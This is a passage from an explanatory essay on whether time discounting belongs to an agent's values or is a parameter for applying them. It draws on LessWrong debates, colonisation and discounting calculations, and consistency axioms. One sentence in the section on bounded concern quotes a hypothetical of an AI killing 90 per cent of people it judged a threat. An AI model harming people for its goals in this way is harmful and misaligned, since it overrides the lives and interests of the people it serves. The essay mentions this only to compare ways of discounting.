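# Time discounting: part of an agent's values, or a parameter for applying them?

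## What is being asked when discounting is called a value or a parameter?

Time discounting means giving an outcome less weight the later it arrives. People do it when they spend money they could have saved, and governments do it when they weigh the cost of a sea wall today against the floods it will prevent in sixty years. Economists have mostly studied how steeply people discount, and philosophers whether they should. A more basic question is what kind of thing discounting is. A woman who discounts may care about having things soon in the way she cares about her children or about not being in pain. Or discounting may be a parameter in how she pursues what she cares about, which could change while she still cared about the same things.

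On the value view, an agent's discounting is part of what it values. On the parameter view, discounting is part of how the agent applies its values, and it could change while the values stay the same.

The choice between these views matters in practice. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, proposed that an AI should act on what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. He called this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Anyone who tried to implement it would have to decide which features of actual human minds to keep, including how they treat time.

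### The formula and a small example

A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents what an agent prefers. A discount function D(t) gives the weight that the agent puts on utility arriving after a delay t, with D(0) = 1. Discounting is exponential when the weight shrinks by the same proportion in every period, so that D(t) = δ^t, where δ is the discount factor. The value of a whole sequence of outcomes, seen from now, is then

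U = Σ δ^t u(x_t) = u(x_0) + δ u(x_1) + δ² u(x_2) + …

Here x_t is what happens in period t, and u(x_t) is how good that is for the agent when it happens.

If δ = 0.9 and each period is a year, the weights run 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, falling to about 0.35 after ten years and 0.005 after fifty. Suppose an agent with this δ can have 10 units of utility now or 12 units later. If the 12 units would come in one year, they count for 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, and the agent waits. If they would come in two years, they count for 0.81 × 12 = 9.72, and the agent takes the 10. An agent with δ = 1 does not discount at all and waits in both cases. Economists more often quote a discount rate ρ, where δ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a δ of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11 per cent a year. Discounting can also take other shapes, such as hyperbolic discounting, for example D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), which is steep over short delays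 and shallow over long ones.

The formula has two utility functions. Lowercase u assigns a value to what happens in a single period, and capital U assigns a value to the entire sequence. The discount factor is part of U but not of u, and much of the later dispute depends on which of the two a person means by "my utility function".

Paul Samuelson introduced the formula to economics in a 1937 article. According to *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, the article was mainly about measuring utility, and choice over time was incidental. Samuelson did not offer the formula as an account of what people value. The survey *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reports that he considered it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises such a sum, and that he denied any connection between his "utility" and welfare. Economists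 still adopted the model almost immediately, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest.

Their predecessors had given several reasons why people save or fail to. John Rae, writing in 1834, listed the wish to leave something to one's heirs, the capacity for self-restraint, the uncertainty of life, and the pull of immediate pleasure. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk added that people imagine their future wants poorly. As Frederick and colleagues tell it, Samuelson's model compressed all of this into "a single parameter". Here "parameter" only means a number in a formula, so using the word doesn't settle whether discounting is a value. Concern for one's heirs looks like a value if anything does, the likelihood of dying of fever in a colonial port is a fact about the port, and a failure to imagine old age is a mistake. The δ that an economist infers from someone's choices may reflect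 a mixture of values, facts, and mistakes.

### Wanting it sooner, and having reasons to want it sooner

Some of that mixture is easy to separate in principle. Instrumental discounting gives less weight to later goods because of something other than the delay itself, such as the chance of dying first or the return on an investment. Pure time preference gives less weight to later wellbeing just because it is later, after allowing for risk, growth and other causes. Frederick and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, and "time preference" for the preference for immediate over delayed utility.

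The two can produce identical numbers. Suppose an agent has no preference for sooner over later but runs a one-in-ten risk of dying each year. Its chance of surviving two years is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so a reward of 12 units in two years has an expected utility of 9.72, and this agent also takes the 10 units now. If the risk of death is removed, it waits for the 12, while an agent with a pure time preference of the same size still takes the 10.

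What an agent discounts matters as well as why. Preston Greene, in *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, cites the philosopher John Broome's observation that economists typically discount commodities, the sort of things markets trade, while philosophers have people's wellbeing in mind. Broome thinks there are sound reasons to discount most commodities, and a person can accept them all without discounting wellbeing.

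Philosophers disagree about what makes a time preference "pure". Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson define a pure time preference as one that a person holds *merely* because of when something occurs. Hardly any real preference meets that standard, since ageing and the prospect of death affect every choice about the future, and the philosopher Craig Callender concludes that there are no pure time preferences. Greene requires only that nearness itself be one of the reasons for the preference. Someone offered one cookie now or two tomorrow may worry that the experimenter is lying, that the cookies will go stale, or that the appetite will pass, and may also prefer the one cookie partly because it comes sooner. This looser test suits the present question better, because the question is whether to classify as a value or a parameter the preference that remains when the other reasons are removed,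 even if it never acts alone.

### How the question arose

In 2008 Yudkowsky published a blog post against discount rates. He accepted instrumental discounting but objected to the idea that wellbeing itself matters less because it comes later. He could not see why clean water for a poor family should be more important this year than clean water for a similar family next year. He wanted to keep human values but drop the discounting.

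In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Rationalists don't care about the future*, Goetz (2011) calculated that an agent which discounts exponentially while it colonises the galaxy puts almost no weight on anything distant in time. Many readers took this as a reason to doubt that they discount in that way. One called the post a long way of saying that "your utility function doesn't actually include temporal discounting". Another thought it reduced exponential discounting to absurdity, since people do not want to ignore what happens fifty years from now. Goetz had tried to pre-empt this objection in the post. He argued that feeling that one cares about the future is weak evidence, because people's reactions to imagined scenarios often fail to match their utility calculations, and the reaction is usually at fault when they disagree.

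In a short follow-up, *Values vs. parameters*, Goetz (2011) observes that his critics' reply works only if the shape of a person's discount function is part of that person's utility function. They reasoned that exponential discounting implies indifference to the far future, that they were not indifferent, and that their utility functions therefore did not discount exponentially. The last step assumes that discounting is a value. If discounting were only a parameter, a person could care about the far future and still have the parameter set wrong.

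Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted to keep human values while leaving out discounting, though he knew that humans appear to discount. Goetz inferred that he had to suppose discounting was not one of those values. So the same community was relying on the value view to answer one argument and on the parameter view to make another. The follow-up ends with the question, "Is your time-discounting function a value, or a value parameter?"

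Yudkowsky could get around this by saying that human discounting is all instrumental, so there is no value to give up. Or he could grant that people value nearness but argue that their other values give them reason to reject it, just as a sense of fairness may give someone reason to reject their own prejudices. Goetz noticed that some of Yudkowsky's arguments were of this second kind, and it bothered him that they use an agent's values to set the parameter by which the agent applies its values. He suspected that this circularity could introduce false solutions, as multiplying both sides of an equation by a variable can. For example, x = 2 has one solution, but multiplying both sides by x gives x² = 2x, which also has the solution x = 0. Goetz allowed that some recursive equations do have unique solutions, but did not take the question further.

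### Four things a parameter could be

Goetz did not define "parameter", and the people who discussed the post supplied at least four senses between them.

Some took him to mean an instrumental value, something useful for getting what one wants, as money is. One reader said they kept their own discounting instrumental as far as they could, so it was not part of their ultimate values. A commenter on the earlier post had already explained that instrumental discounting is conditional. Someone who discounts because investments grow exponentially has reason to stop when the growth stops, whereas an intrinsic discount rate applies in all conditions.

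Goetz rejected this reading. He argued that if discounting were instrumental, an agent could set it according to its values, which would be very similar to calling it part of them. This reply is weak, because an agent's values can determine something without including it. A woman's wish to stay dry, together with the forecast, determines whether she carries an umbrella, but carrying an umbrella isn't one of her values. Goetz also held that the division into intrinsic and instrumental values is probably bankrupt, because human values didn't begin as an intrinsic core to which people added the means of serving it, just as children don't learn a few fundamental words and define the rest from them. This may well be right as history, but as one of his critics pointed out, an agent about to modify itself still needs the division, because it has to know what to protect and what to drop once it stops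 being useful. Humanity would be in that situation under CEV.

The division is hard to apply. One rule of thumb in the same thread is that whatever young babies want is intrinsic and whatever varies between cultures is probably instrumental. Discounting seems to fit both categories, since babies seem impatient, but Frederick and colleagues report "spectacular variation" in measured discount rates, both across and within studies. In any case, Goetz had set this kind of discounting aside and was asking about what remains once uncertainty is factored out.

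Goetz himself proposed that a parameter is a quantity that logic constrains, whatever the agent values. His rule was that a mathematical mistake, such as believing that 1 + 1 = 3, is never a value, and he thought that discounting had to be exponential or absent on similar grounds. If he was right, logic fixes the shape of the discount curve but leaves the discount factor open. It could be 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and these lead to very different lives. A logical constraint also doesn't distinguish parameters from values. Decision theorists commonly require preferences to be transitive, so that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, but they still call what the agent prefers within that limit its values.

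In a more promising sense, discounting is an approximation for daily use. One commenter distinguished a person's real values, which they would reach after a long process of questioning their intuitions and modifying themselves until those intuitions cohere, from the used values that guide their decisions in the meantime. The commenter hypothesized that there is a function f(p, U), where p is the amount of discounting, such that p = 0 approximates our real values and some p greater than 0 approximates our used values. The commenter added that Yudkowsky might have had this in mind. One merit of the hypothesis is that it could be false, since people might reflect for as long as they liked and still want things sooner.

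Another reader suggested a similar test, in which something is a parameter if a person can be happier acting against it than following it. Saving for an early retirement would probably make that reader happier than spending the money on candy bars and cinema tickets, so discounting counts as a parameter. But the result depends on how happiness is added up. The agent in the example above, which takes 10 units now, would be happier with 12 units in two years if a unit then counts as much as a unit now. Under the agent's own weights, the 12 units count as only 9.72, so it would not be happier. Using equal weights therefore assumes in advance that discounting is not part of the agent's values. The test could also classify a value such as honesty as a parameter, since a man who values honesty might be happier as a liar.

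The last sense, which the letter p suggests, is purely formal. A parameter in this sense is a function's argument, which can be set to different numbers.

### Whether the distinction is empty

This formal sense drew the sharpest objection in the thread. Let U be the state of the universe, f the agent's values and p the parameter. Once p has a value, one can define a function F(U) = f(p, U), which gives the same rankings without p as an input. The objector asked why p should be separated out at all, and how being unsure about p differs from being unsure about one's utility function. Goetz answered that this was the question he had raised in his post, and that people have long assumed it makes sense to speak of the same utility function with different parameters, but he did not argue that the assumption is sound.

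The objection is correct as far as it goes. A table that assigns 10 to "10 units now" and 9.72 to "12 units in two years" fully describes the discounting agent for that choice without using δ. We can also turn a person's love of music into a parameter by multiplying her enjoyment of music by a number m wherever it occurs in her utility function. So the way the function is written cannot settle whether discounting is a value or a parameter.

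The ambiguity of "utility function" explains part of the clash. If the term means U, the ranking of whole sequences, it includes discounting by definition, and Goetz's critics were entitled to their inference. Yudkowsky could drop discounting and keep the utility function if the term means u, the rating of a single period, which excludes discounting by definition. In the discussion of *Rationalists don't care about the future*, one participant held that talk of a discount function makes sense only for agents that have both a function that evaluates the world at a given moment and another that weights each moment. For such agents the verbal dispute is easy to clear up, but it is still an open question whether anything about the agent itself, as opposed to the notation, makes the second function more dispensable than the first.

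A setting would count as a parameter if it could change while the agent, by its own standards, still wanted the same things. For example, a chess player who learns to look eight moves ahead instead of four still wants to win, and she would have welcomed the change beforehand. In the thread's example, a man who collects paperclips in 2011 buys a ticket to a paperclip conference, but by 2012 he is bored with them and goes to Disneyland. One reader saw no crucial difference between this and the inconsistency that comes from discounting. Another disagreed, saying that the man got less fun out of paperclips but valued fun as much as before. Had he known he would be bored, he would not have bought the ticket, and he would not have minded the change.

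Discounting because of danger fits this pattern. If the agent with the one-in-ten risk of death learns that the risk is gone, it will raise its δ from 0.9 to 1 and regard itself as wanting what it always wanted. Pure time preference is a harder case. Imagine that a woman whose δ is 0.9 for no further reason is offered a pill that would raise it to 0.99. After taking the pill, she would wait two years for the 12 units, which would then count for about 11.8. Before taking it, she values that same choice at 9.72, less than the 10 she could have had. The pill leaves her worse off by her present U, so she has the same sort of reason to refuse it as a music lover has to refuse a pill that would make music dull.

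She might reply that U is not her standard, because she cares about the quality of each year as she lives it, which u records, and she never chose the weights. But u does not determine how to trade one year against another, so she needs some weights in order to act, even if they are all equal. This is probably the best way to read Goetz's remark, in a reply to the commenter Wei Dai, that a parameter is something "you need to set to implement your values" without knowing how to set it. However, the weights also decide which of two lives she will choose, and deciding between lives is a large part of what people expect values to do. The parameter view therefore needs a standard, distinct from her present U but still recognisably hers, by which one setting of δ serves her better than another. If there is no such standard, a change in δ is a change in what she wants.

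## How much would an exponential discounter care about the distant future?

Under exponential discounting, a rate that seems small over one year has a very large effect over a century. An agent with δ = 0.9 gives an outcome 10 per cent less weight if it is delayed by a year, and more than 99.99 per cent less if it is delayed by a hundred years. In *Rationalists don’t care about the future*, Goetz asked whether the distant future could still matter to a discounting agent that had a galaxy to gain.

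### The colonisation calculation

Goetz imagined a civilisation with the best technology that physics allows, spreading from the centre of the galaxy at the speed of light. He treated the galaxy as a flat disc of 100 billion stars, 50,000 light years in radius, with the stars thinning out evenly from the centre to the rim. After t years the civilisation holds every star within t light years of the centre, or about 120t² − 0.0016t³ stars. Goetz left out the t³ term, which accounts for the thinning, and which is tiny for the first few centuries. He also assumed that the civilisation's utility each year is proportional to the number of stars it holds, and that it never uses them up. These assumptions overstate the future's value, since a real civilisation would spread more slowly and exhaust some of its stars.

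For the discount rate Goetz looked to investment returns, which double an investor's money about every ten years, although market returns may be poor evidence of how much people prefer sooner to later. An outcome then loses half its weight with every ten years of delay. In symbols, D(t) = e^(−at), with a = 0.1 ln 2, or about 0.069. The value of the whole future, seen from the start, is

∫₀^∞ 120t² e^(−at) dt = 240/a³ ≈ 720,700

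where one unit is one star held for one year at full weight. As the years pass, the number of stars rises and the weight falls:

| Year | Stars held | Weight | Stars × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,000 | 1/2 | 6,000 |
| 30 | 108,000 | 1/8 | 13,500 |
| 100 | 1.2 million | 1/1,024 | about 1,170 |
| 200 | 4.8 million | about 1/1,050,000 | about 4.6 |
| 1,000 | about 120 million | about 1/10³⁰ | about 10⁻²² |

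Between year 100 and year 200 the civilisation quadruples its stars, but the weight on each falls by a factor of 1,024. The discount eventually outweighs any polynomial growth. A quantity that grows like tⁿ grows at a rate of n/t a year, which falls as t increases, while the weight falls at the constant rate a. Once t passes n/a, the total discounted value shrinks permanently. This happens after about 29 years for the disc, where n = 2, and after about 43 years for a ball-shaped galaxy, where the number of stars would grow like t³. Only exponential growth could keep up with the discount, and a civilisation that can neither travel faster than light nor get unlimited value from each star cannot grow exponentially for long.

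### The corrected figures

By year T, the civilisation has received this share of the total:

1 − e^(−aT) (1 + aT + (aT)²/2)

For T = 10 this is 3.3 per cent, or about 24,000 units out of 720,700. Half the value falls within about 39 years, and 99 per cent within about 121.

Goetz's post swaps the value before year ten with the value after it, putting about 97 per cent in the first ten years and 3.3 per cent in all the time after. A commenter called Dreaded_Anomaly pointed out the mistake, but Goetz did not accept the correction and suspected the commenter's software. He replied that if the weight halves every ten years, half the total should come in the first ten. That would be true if the number of stars were fixed, but this civilisation has a hundred times as many in year 100 as in year ten. The wrong figures are still in the post.

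The mistake undermines Goetz's conclusion that a discounting agent need not even consider expanding beyond its own planet. With the corrected figures, an agent that stays at one star gets a total of 1/a, or about 14 units, while an agent that expands gets 720,700. Another commenter had objected that an agent with this utility function does better by expanding. Goetz replied that expansion means giving up something else, but his model makes utility proportional to the number of stars and includes no tradeoff for acquiring them.

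A weaker conclusion still holds, which is that the agent would care a great deal about the next century and hardly at all about anything later. If the whole civilisation went extinct in year 500, the loss would be less than a trillionth of the total discounted value.

How far ahead the agent cares depends on its discount rate, a. In this model, half the value falls within 2.7/a years and 99 per cent within 8.4/a. At 1 per cent a year, 99 per cent falls within about 840 years, and at a tenth of a per cent, within a little over 8,000. As Dreaded_Anomaly observed, for any date, some rate is low enough that the agent cares about what happens up to then. Even so, for an agent that discounts at a tenth of a per cent, nearly all the value comes long before the colonists reach the rim in year 50,000. This is why exponential discounting fits poorly with longtermism, the view that the long-run future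 should have great weight in what we do now. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, list it among the ways to handle a future of infinite value, and note that it supports longtermism much less.

Goetz also considered what would happen if minds ran faster. Suppose people experience a hundred years in each calendar year and discount by experienced time. Then a is a hundred times larger, and the weight halves about every five weeks. Half the value falls within five months and 99 per cent within fifteen. The share left after year ten is about 2 × 10⁻²⁷, as Goetz correctly calculated. His claim about staying at home also becomes plausible for a civilisation that starts from Earth. The nearest star to the Sun is more than four light years away, so the weight would halve over forty times before anyone arrived.

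### Five per cent a year

Yudkowsky's 2008 post against discount rates uses a rate of 5 per cent a year (δ = 0.95). At that rate, sparing one person from torture today is worth as much as sparing 168 people a century from now, because 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 1/168. Yudkowsky also used the example of Giordano Bruno, a philosopher whom the Roman Inquisition burned at the stake in 1600, 408 years before the post. He argued that anyone with a 5 per cent rate in their pure preferences should be willing to burn 1,226,786,652 people in 2008 to save Bruno.

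The Bruno example is more striking than the torture example, but it is weaker evidence. It involves killing over a billion people to save one, which many would refuse to do whatever they thought about time. It also relies on the assumption that someone who discounts the future must give past outcomes more weight than present ones. The formula does imply this if t can be negative, since δ^(−408) is very large, but a person could discount the future without giving the past extra weight. The torture example avoids both problems because it concerns the future and can be framed as a choice about which of two harms to prevent.

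A lower discount rate doesn't remove the problem, because it has the same effect over a longer time. *The Cryonics reductio against pure time preference* mentions a version of the argument in which Tutankhamun's life would outweigh billions of present ones. He died more than 3,300 years ago, so an annual rate well below 1 per cent is enough to give that result.

### Time machines and freezers

Yudkowsky presented the Bruno example as a translation of an argument he had heard from Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run consequences of AI. Shulman argued that an AI with a 5 per cent discount rate would have a nearly infinite incentive to devote everything it had to attempting time travel. Under such a discount, a benefit counts for exponentially more the further back in time it occurs, so even a minute chance of reaching the distant past would justify almost any sacrifice. At 5 per cent,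 a one-in-a-trillion chance of delivering a benefit 540 years ago is worth slightly more than the certainty of delivering it now. A commenter on *Rationalists don’t care about the future* calculated a more extreme case using a much lower discount rate, with the weight halving every thousand years. One year of life for one person at the beginning of the universe would then be worth about 10^4,154,214 years of life today.

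Goetz replied that a utility function should not extend into the past like this, and that it would be more reasonable to discount by distance from the present in both directions, so that D(t) = δ^|t|. Nothing then counts for more than the present, and the incentive disappears. Another commenter, benelliott, objected that this rule is inconsistent over time. An agent that follows it in 2000 prefers a benefit in 2010 to an equal benefit in 2020, because 2010 is nearer. In 2030 it prefers the benefit in 2020, for the same reason. An agent that cannot change the past could tolerate this inconsistency, but the rule was adopted to deal with agents that have time machines, and such an agent might travel back and undo its own earlier choice.

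A commenter on Goetz's follow-up, *Is your time-discounting function a value, or a value parameter?*, gave a better reply, noting that human time preference is based on a person's own experience of time, which turning back the clock does not change. If I set off for 1600 now, I still have to wait to arrive. So an agent that discounts along its own experienced time has no special reason to want a time machine.

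Shulman pointed out in the thread under *Rationalists don't care about the future* that an agent which discounts by experienced time, and can halt its experience in digital or cryonic storage, should stay in storage for as long as possible while probes or other people colonise the galaxy. It would wake to enormous wealth without having experienced any delay. *The Cryonics reductio against pure time preference* argues that an agent which discounts by calendar time would find it pointless to be frozen and revived in a hundred years, because even a long and happy new life would come too late to count for much. At Yudkowsky's 5 per cent, each year of that life would count for about two days of life now. A reader replied that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, so the conclusion may not be as absurd as it is meant to be.

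These cases are odd, but they show that the formula doesn't specify what "delay" means. It could mean time on the calendar, distance from the present in either direction, or time as the agent experiences it. In ordinary life the three nearly always match for future events, so it is hard to tell from ordinary choices which of them, if any, a person discounts by.

### Whether the conclusions count against the discounting

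Many of Goetz's readers took his result as a sign that they do not discount exponentially. One of them, jimrandomh, thought it counted against any discounting steeper than a polynomial. Shulman added that people care more about themselves than about future generations, but not much more about the hundredth generation from now than about the hundred-and-first. But at a 5 per cent rate, with 25 years to a generation, the hundred-and-first would count for little more than a quarter as much as the hundredth.

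Goetz gave little weight to people's feelings about remote cases, and added that their behavior doesn't match those feelings: "Everybody thinks they care about the future; yet few act as if they do." He has a point about the galaxy, since nobody has reliable feelings about 10⁻²⁷ of anything. And a person who is shocked that year 500 counts for nothing may never have done anything for its sake.

His reply works less well against the torture example, which people can judge without a feeling for large numbers. People do often give up an intuition because of a calculation, but usually because they accept the premises and come to see that the intuition was mistaken. Here the calculation only shows what a 5 per cent rate implies. Someone who rejects the result has made no error in arithmetic, and may be denying that they discount at that rate. The evidence that they do comes from choices about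 money over years or decades, and Goetz extends it to other people's lives over centuries.

One commenter, Morendil, asked why "actual humans don't work that way" should count against exponential discounting and not against maximising utility, which actual humans don't do either. If utility maximisation can be an ideal that people fall short of, exponential discounting might be one too. But people often accept the ideal of consistent choice when someone explains it to them, even if they still fall short of it, whereas few people who learn what a 5 per cent rate implies for torture victims in a hundred years decide to care less about them.

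That reaction could supply the separate standard that the parameter view needs. A woman who discounts steeply in daily life but recoils from the torture example has a judgement against which to check her δ. A defender of the value view can reply that this judgement was part of her values all along and that her daily choices express them badly. Either way, the judgement may cover only part of what she discounts. Another reader of the post, AlexMennen, reported that his concern for strangers did not change with time, while he discounted the wellbeing of people he knew, and his own wellbeing more heavily still. The torture example concerns strangers, so it cannot show that someone who would rather have their own holiday this year than next is wrong about themselves.

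### Concern that is bounded instead of discounted

Some people resist dropping the discount because they fear how an agent would act without it. If future value is not discounted, the first 120 years of Goetz's model contain only about three parts in a hundred million of the value that accumulates before the colonists reach the rim, so any present sacrifice would be worthwhile if it made the expansion slightly more likely. Goetz saw this danger and remarked that an AI that did not care about the future might neglect to colonise space, but at least it would not kill 90 per cent of the people on Earth because they posed a threat during a risky transition.

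Shulman offered a way to avoid both extremes. He wrote of happy people in distant galaxies with whom he would never interact: "I don’t care if they are 5 years in the future or a billion." But he did not care about them "additively and unboundedly", which would mean that twice as many people always mattered twice as much. His concern had a limit, and he thought temporal discounting was a bad way to represent it.

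Suppose an agent's concern for such people is bounded, so that N of them, whenever they live, have a total importance to it of B × N/(N + K), where B is the ceiling and K is the number at which concern reaches half of B. If K is a billion, the first billion people contribute half of B, the next two billion together contribute a quarter, and no number of people contributes more than B. Like an exponential discounter, this agent will refuse to ruin the present for the sake of the galaxy. But the discounter would give up a great deal to move the same happy population from the year 3000 to the year 2100, while the agent with bounded concern would give up nothing, because its formula doesn't include the date.

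They also react differently to doubts about physics. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, pointed out in the thread that nobody can be certain of the limits on growth that Goetz assumed. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that resources could grow at 8 per cent a year for ever, perhaps because a civilisation could create new universes. Goetz's weight falls at only about 7 per cent a year, so in that scenario the discounted value of each later year keeps rising. After about 1,300 years it is large enough to make up for the million-to-one odds. The exponential discounter, who seemed indifferent to anything beyond the next century or so, now has reason to stake everything on that chance, and its total has no finite value. Shulman concluded that discounting fails even at its recommended purpose, which is to keep concern for the far future from requiring large sacrifices now. Bounded concern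 achieves this whatever the physics, because no future can be worth more than B.

The ceiling has its own drawback, because how much it matters that a stranger's life goes well then depends on how many other strangers there are. With K at a billion, once nine billion people are living well in distant places, one more counts for a hundredth of what the first did. People who object to discounting by date may find this no easier to accept.

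## Does consistency require discounting to be exponential?

Goetz held that a mathematical mistake is never a value, so he concluded that discounting must be exponential or absent. In the discussion of *Is your time-discounting function a value, or a value parameter?*, he said that every other form leads to inconsistencies. If he was right, anyone extrapolating a person's values could discard much of how that person treats time, however much the person cares about it.

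The argument depends on two claims that are weaker than they look. The first is that non-exponential discounting makes an agent inconsistent. The second is that this inconsistency is the same kind of mistake as believing that 1 + 1 = 3.

### How a preference reverses

Take an agent that discounts hyperbolically, with D(t) = 1/(1 + t) and t in years. It can have 10 units of utility in year 5 or 15 units in year 7. Its view of the choice depends on when it considers it:

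| Date of judgement | 10 units in year 5 | 15 units in year 7 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 | 15/8 ≈ 1.88 | the 15 |
| Year 2 | 10/4 = 2.5 | 15/6 = 2.5 | neither |
| Year 5 | 10 | 15/3 = 5 | the 10 |

The rewards and their dates are the same throughout. This is a preference reversal, a change of preference between two dated outcomes caused only by the passage of time.

An exponential discounter with δ = 0.8 values the earlier reward at 3.28 and the later one at 3.15 in year 0, and at 10 and 9.6 in year 5, so it prefers the earlier reward both times. At every date the later reward is worth 1.5 × 0.8² = 0.96 times as much as the earlier one, because a two-year delay always reduces value by the same proportion. With δ = 0.9 the ratio is 1.215, so the agent always prefers to wait.

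To see why other curves fail, suppose an agent compares a units of utility after a delay of x with b units after a delay of x + d. It prefers to wait if b/a is greater than D(x)/D(x + d). As time passes, x shrinks and the gap d stays the same. If D(x)/D(x + d) takes different values at two different delays, there are rewards whose ratio b/a lies between those values, and the agent's preference between them will reverse. To rule out every reversal, D(x + d)/D(x) must be the same for all x. At x = 0 it equals D(d), since D(0) = 1, and so

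D(x + d) = D(x) D(d)

for all x and d. It follows that D(2) = D(1)², D(3) = D(1)³ and so on, which is exponential discounting with δ = D(1). An agent that does not discount also passes, with δ = 1.

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz asked when someone who keeps re-evaluating a plan will go on following it, and found that only exponential discounting guarantees this. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, credits this result with making exponential discounting a standard of rationality. Neither Samuelson nor Frank Ramsey, who had used it in 1928, had recommended it as one.

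People usually want to avoid reversals because others can exploit them. In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky described an agent whose 2008 self pays a dollar to secure option A in 2011 over option B in 2010, and whose 2009 self pays another dollar to switch back. He thought that any discount curve except the exponential puts an agent in conflict with its future selves.

### The axiom behind the formula

Economists also derived the formula from axioms, which are general conditions on an agent's preferences. Tjalling Koopmans did this in 1960 for streams of consumption, and Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein did it in 1982 for single dated outcomes. Four of Fishburn and Rubinstein's five axioms guarantee a well-defined utility function, and the fifth, stationarity, makes the discounting exponential. An agent's preferences are stationary if postponing two outcomes by the same amount never changes how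 the agent ranks them. In Koopmans's version, adding the same opening period to two streams never changes which one the agent prefers.

A person can violate stationarity without reversing her preferences. The economist Richard Thaler reported in 1981 that people prefer $100 now to $120 in a week, but prefer $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. Many researchers have taken this pattern as a sign of inconsistency. But Callender points out in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (2021) that a person can hold both preferences on the same day, and that they concern different pairs of outcomes, so neither preference has reversed. If she still wants to wait for the $120 when the year is up, she will have kept to her plan, and nobody can make money out of her.

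Stationarity has little appeal of its own. Callender imagines a diner who prefers the sequence fish, vegetables, fish to the sequence vegetables, fish, vegetables. If both now begin with an extra fish dinner, the sequence he preferred has fish two nights in a row, and he may reasonably switch to the other. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes someone whose preferences about wine violate stationarity, even though their present and future selves agree about whether to have wine on day ten. Schwarz thinks time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none.

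### Three conditions

Something more is needed to get from Thaler's pattern to a reversal, and Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, identifies it. Consider three choices between a smaller payment and a larger one a week later:

- **Choice A:** today, between the smaller payment today and the larger one in a week.
- **Choice B:** today, between the smaller payment in four weeks and the larger one in five.
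- **Choice C:** four weeks from now, between the smaller payment that day and the larger one a week later.

B and C involve the same payments on the same dates and differ only in when the person decides. Preferences are *stationary* if the person always chooses the same way in A and B, *time invariant* if they do so in A and C, and *time consistent* if they do so in B and C.

To state this generally, write (x, t) ~ₛ (y, t′) when an agent at time s is indifferent between getting x at t and y at t′. For any outcomes x and y, times s and s′, and delays a and b, the three choices become:

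A: (x, s + a) ~ₛ (y, s + b)

B: (x, s′ + a) ~ₛ (y, s′ + b)

C: (x, s′ + a) ~ₛ′ (y, s′ + b)

Stationarity means that A holds exactly when B does. Time invariance means that A holds exactly when C does. Time consistency means that B holds exactly when C does.

Halevy proves that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Stationarity means that a person's ranking of two dated rewards stays the same when both rewards are delayed equally. Time invariance means that it stays the same when the rewards and the date of choice are all delayed equally, and time consistency means that it stays the same when only the date of choice is delayed. Delaying the rewards and then the date of choice has the same result as delaying them together, so if two of these changes preserve the ranking, the third does too. Nobody can therefore violate exactly one of the conditions.

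A person with Thaler's pattern breaks stationarity, so she must also break at least one of the other two. If she breaks only time invariance, she is consistent. The proof above that only exponential discounting avoids reversals rules out this case by assuming time invariance, meaning that the agent applies the same function of delay at every date.

### Weighting outcomes by date

An agent can give up time invariance and keep time consistency by absolute-date discounting, which weights outcomes by their calendar date rather than by how far off they are. A commenter suggested this to Goetz, adding that humans do not work this way but one could program an AI to do so. Goetz doubted that it would work, saying that distorting time would not prevent reversals. A reader replied that reversals occur when the weight has the form f(t − now), because an event's weight then changes as "now" moves. If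 the weight is just f(t), each event's weight is fixed, so the agent ranks any two events the same way whenever it decides.

The hyperbolic agent above becomes consistent if t in 1/(1 + t) is the calendar year. In year 0 it values the two rewards at 1.67 and 1.88, as before. In year 5 the weights are still 1/6 and 1/8, so it still prefers the 15. But its attitude to waiting is no longer constant. Offered 10 units at once or 15 in two years, it takes the 10 in year 0, because the delay removes two-thirds of the later reward's value. In year 5 the same delay removes only a quarter, so it waits. By year 100 the delay removes about 2 per cent.

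Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, argues that the shape of the curve matters much less than whether the weights attach to dates or to delays. He imagines discounting his eight-year-old daughter's consumption at 10 per cent a year until 2015 and at 5 per cent for the following ten years, because he expects her to grow more patient. When 2014 comes, he will still be content to use 5 per cent for the year after 2015. He would be inconsistent only if he always applied 10 per cent to the next seven years, whatever the date. (Rasmusen calls every date-based schedule "exponential", even when its rate varies, which is a wider use of the word than the usual one.)

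With a constant rate, discounting by date and discounting by delay give the same rankings. Moving the starting point of δ^t multiplies every weight by the same number, so it doesn't matter whether t counts years from now or from some fixed date. The exponential form therefore follows from consistency only if the agent also treats all dates alike.

Goetz's rule holds only if mathematics requires an agent to treat all dates alike, and it doesn't. An agent that discounts by date needs a starting year, and its choice of year may be arbitrary, but arbitrary preferences can still be consistent. Sometimes there is a good reason to care about dates. Strotz's example was champagne, which is worth more on one's birthday than the day after. Callender also mentions economists who defend time-consistent hyperbolic discounting, partly because people can expect to die within a certain number of years. An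 agent that discounts by delay would have a reason to fix its discount weights to dates if it could rewrite them.

### What people do when they choose twice

Most experiments on discounting present only choices A and B, on a single day. Halevy presented all three choices to first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. Each student worked through lists of choices between a payment and another one a week later. When the sooner payment was $100, the later one ranged from $99 to $110 in steps of a dollar, and the point at which a student switched to waiting showed how much extra money they required to wait a week. Other lists used a sooner payment of $10.

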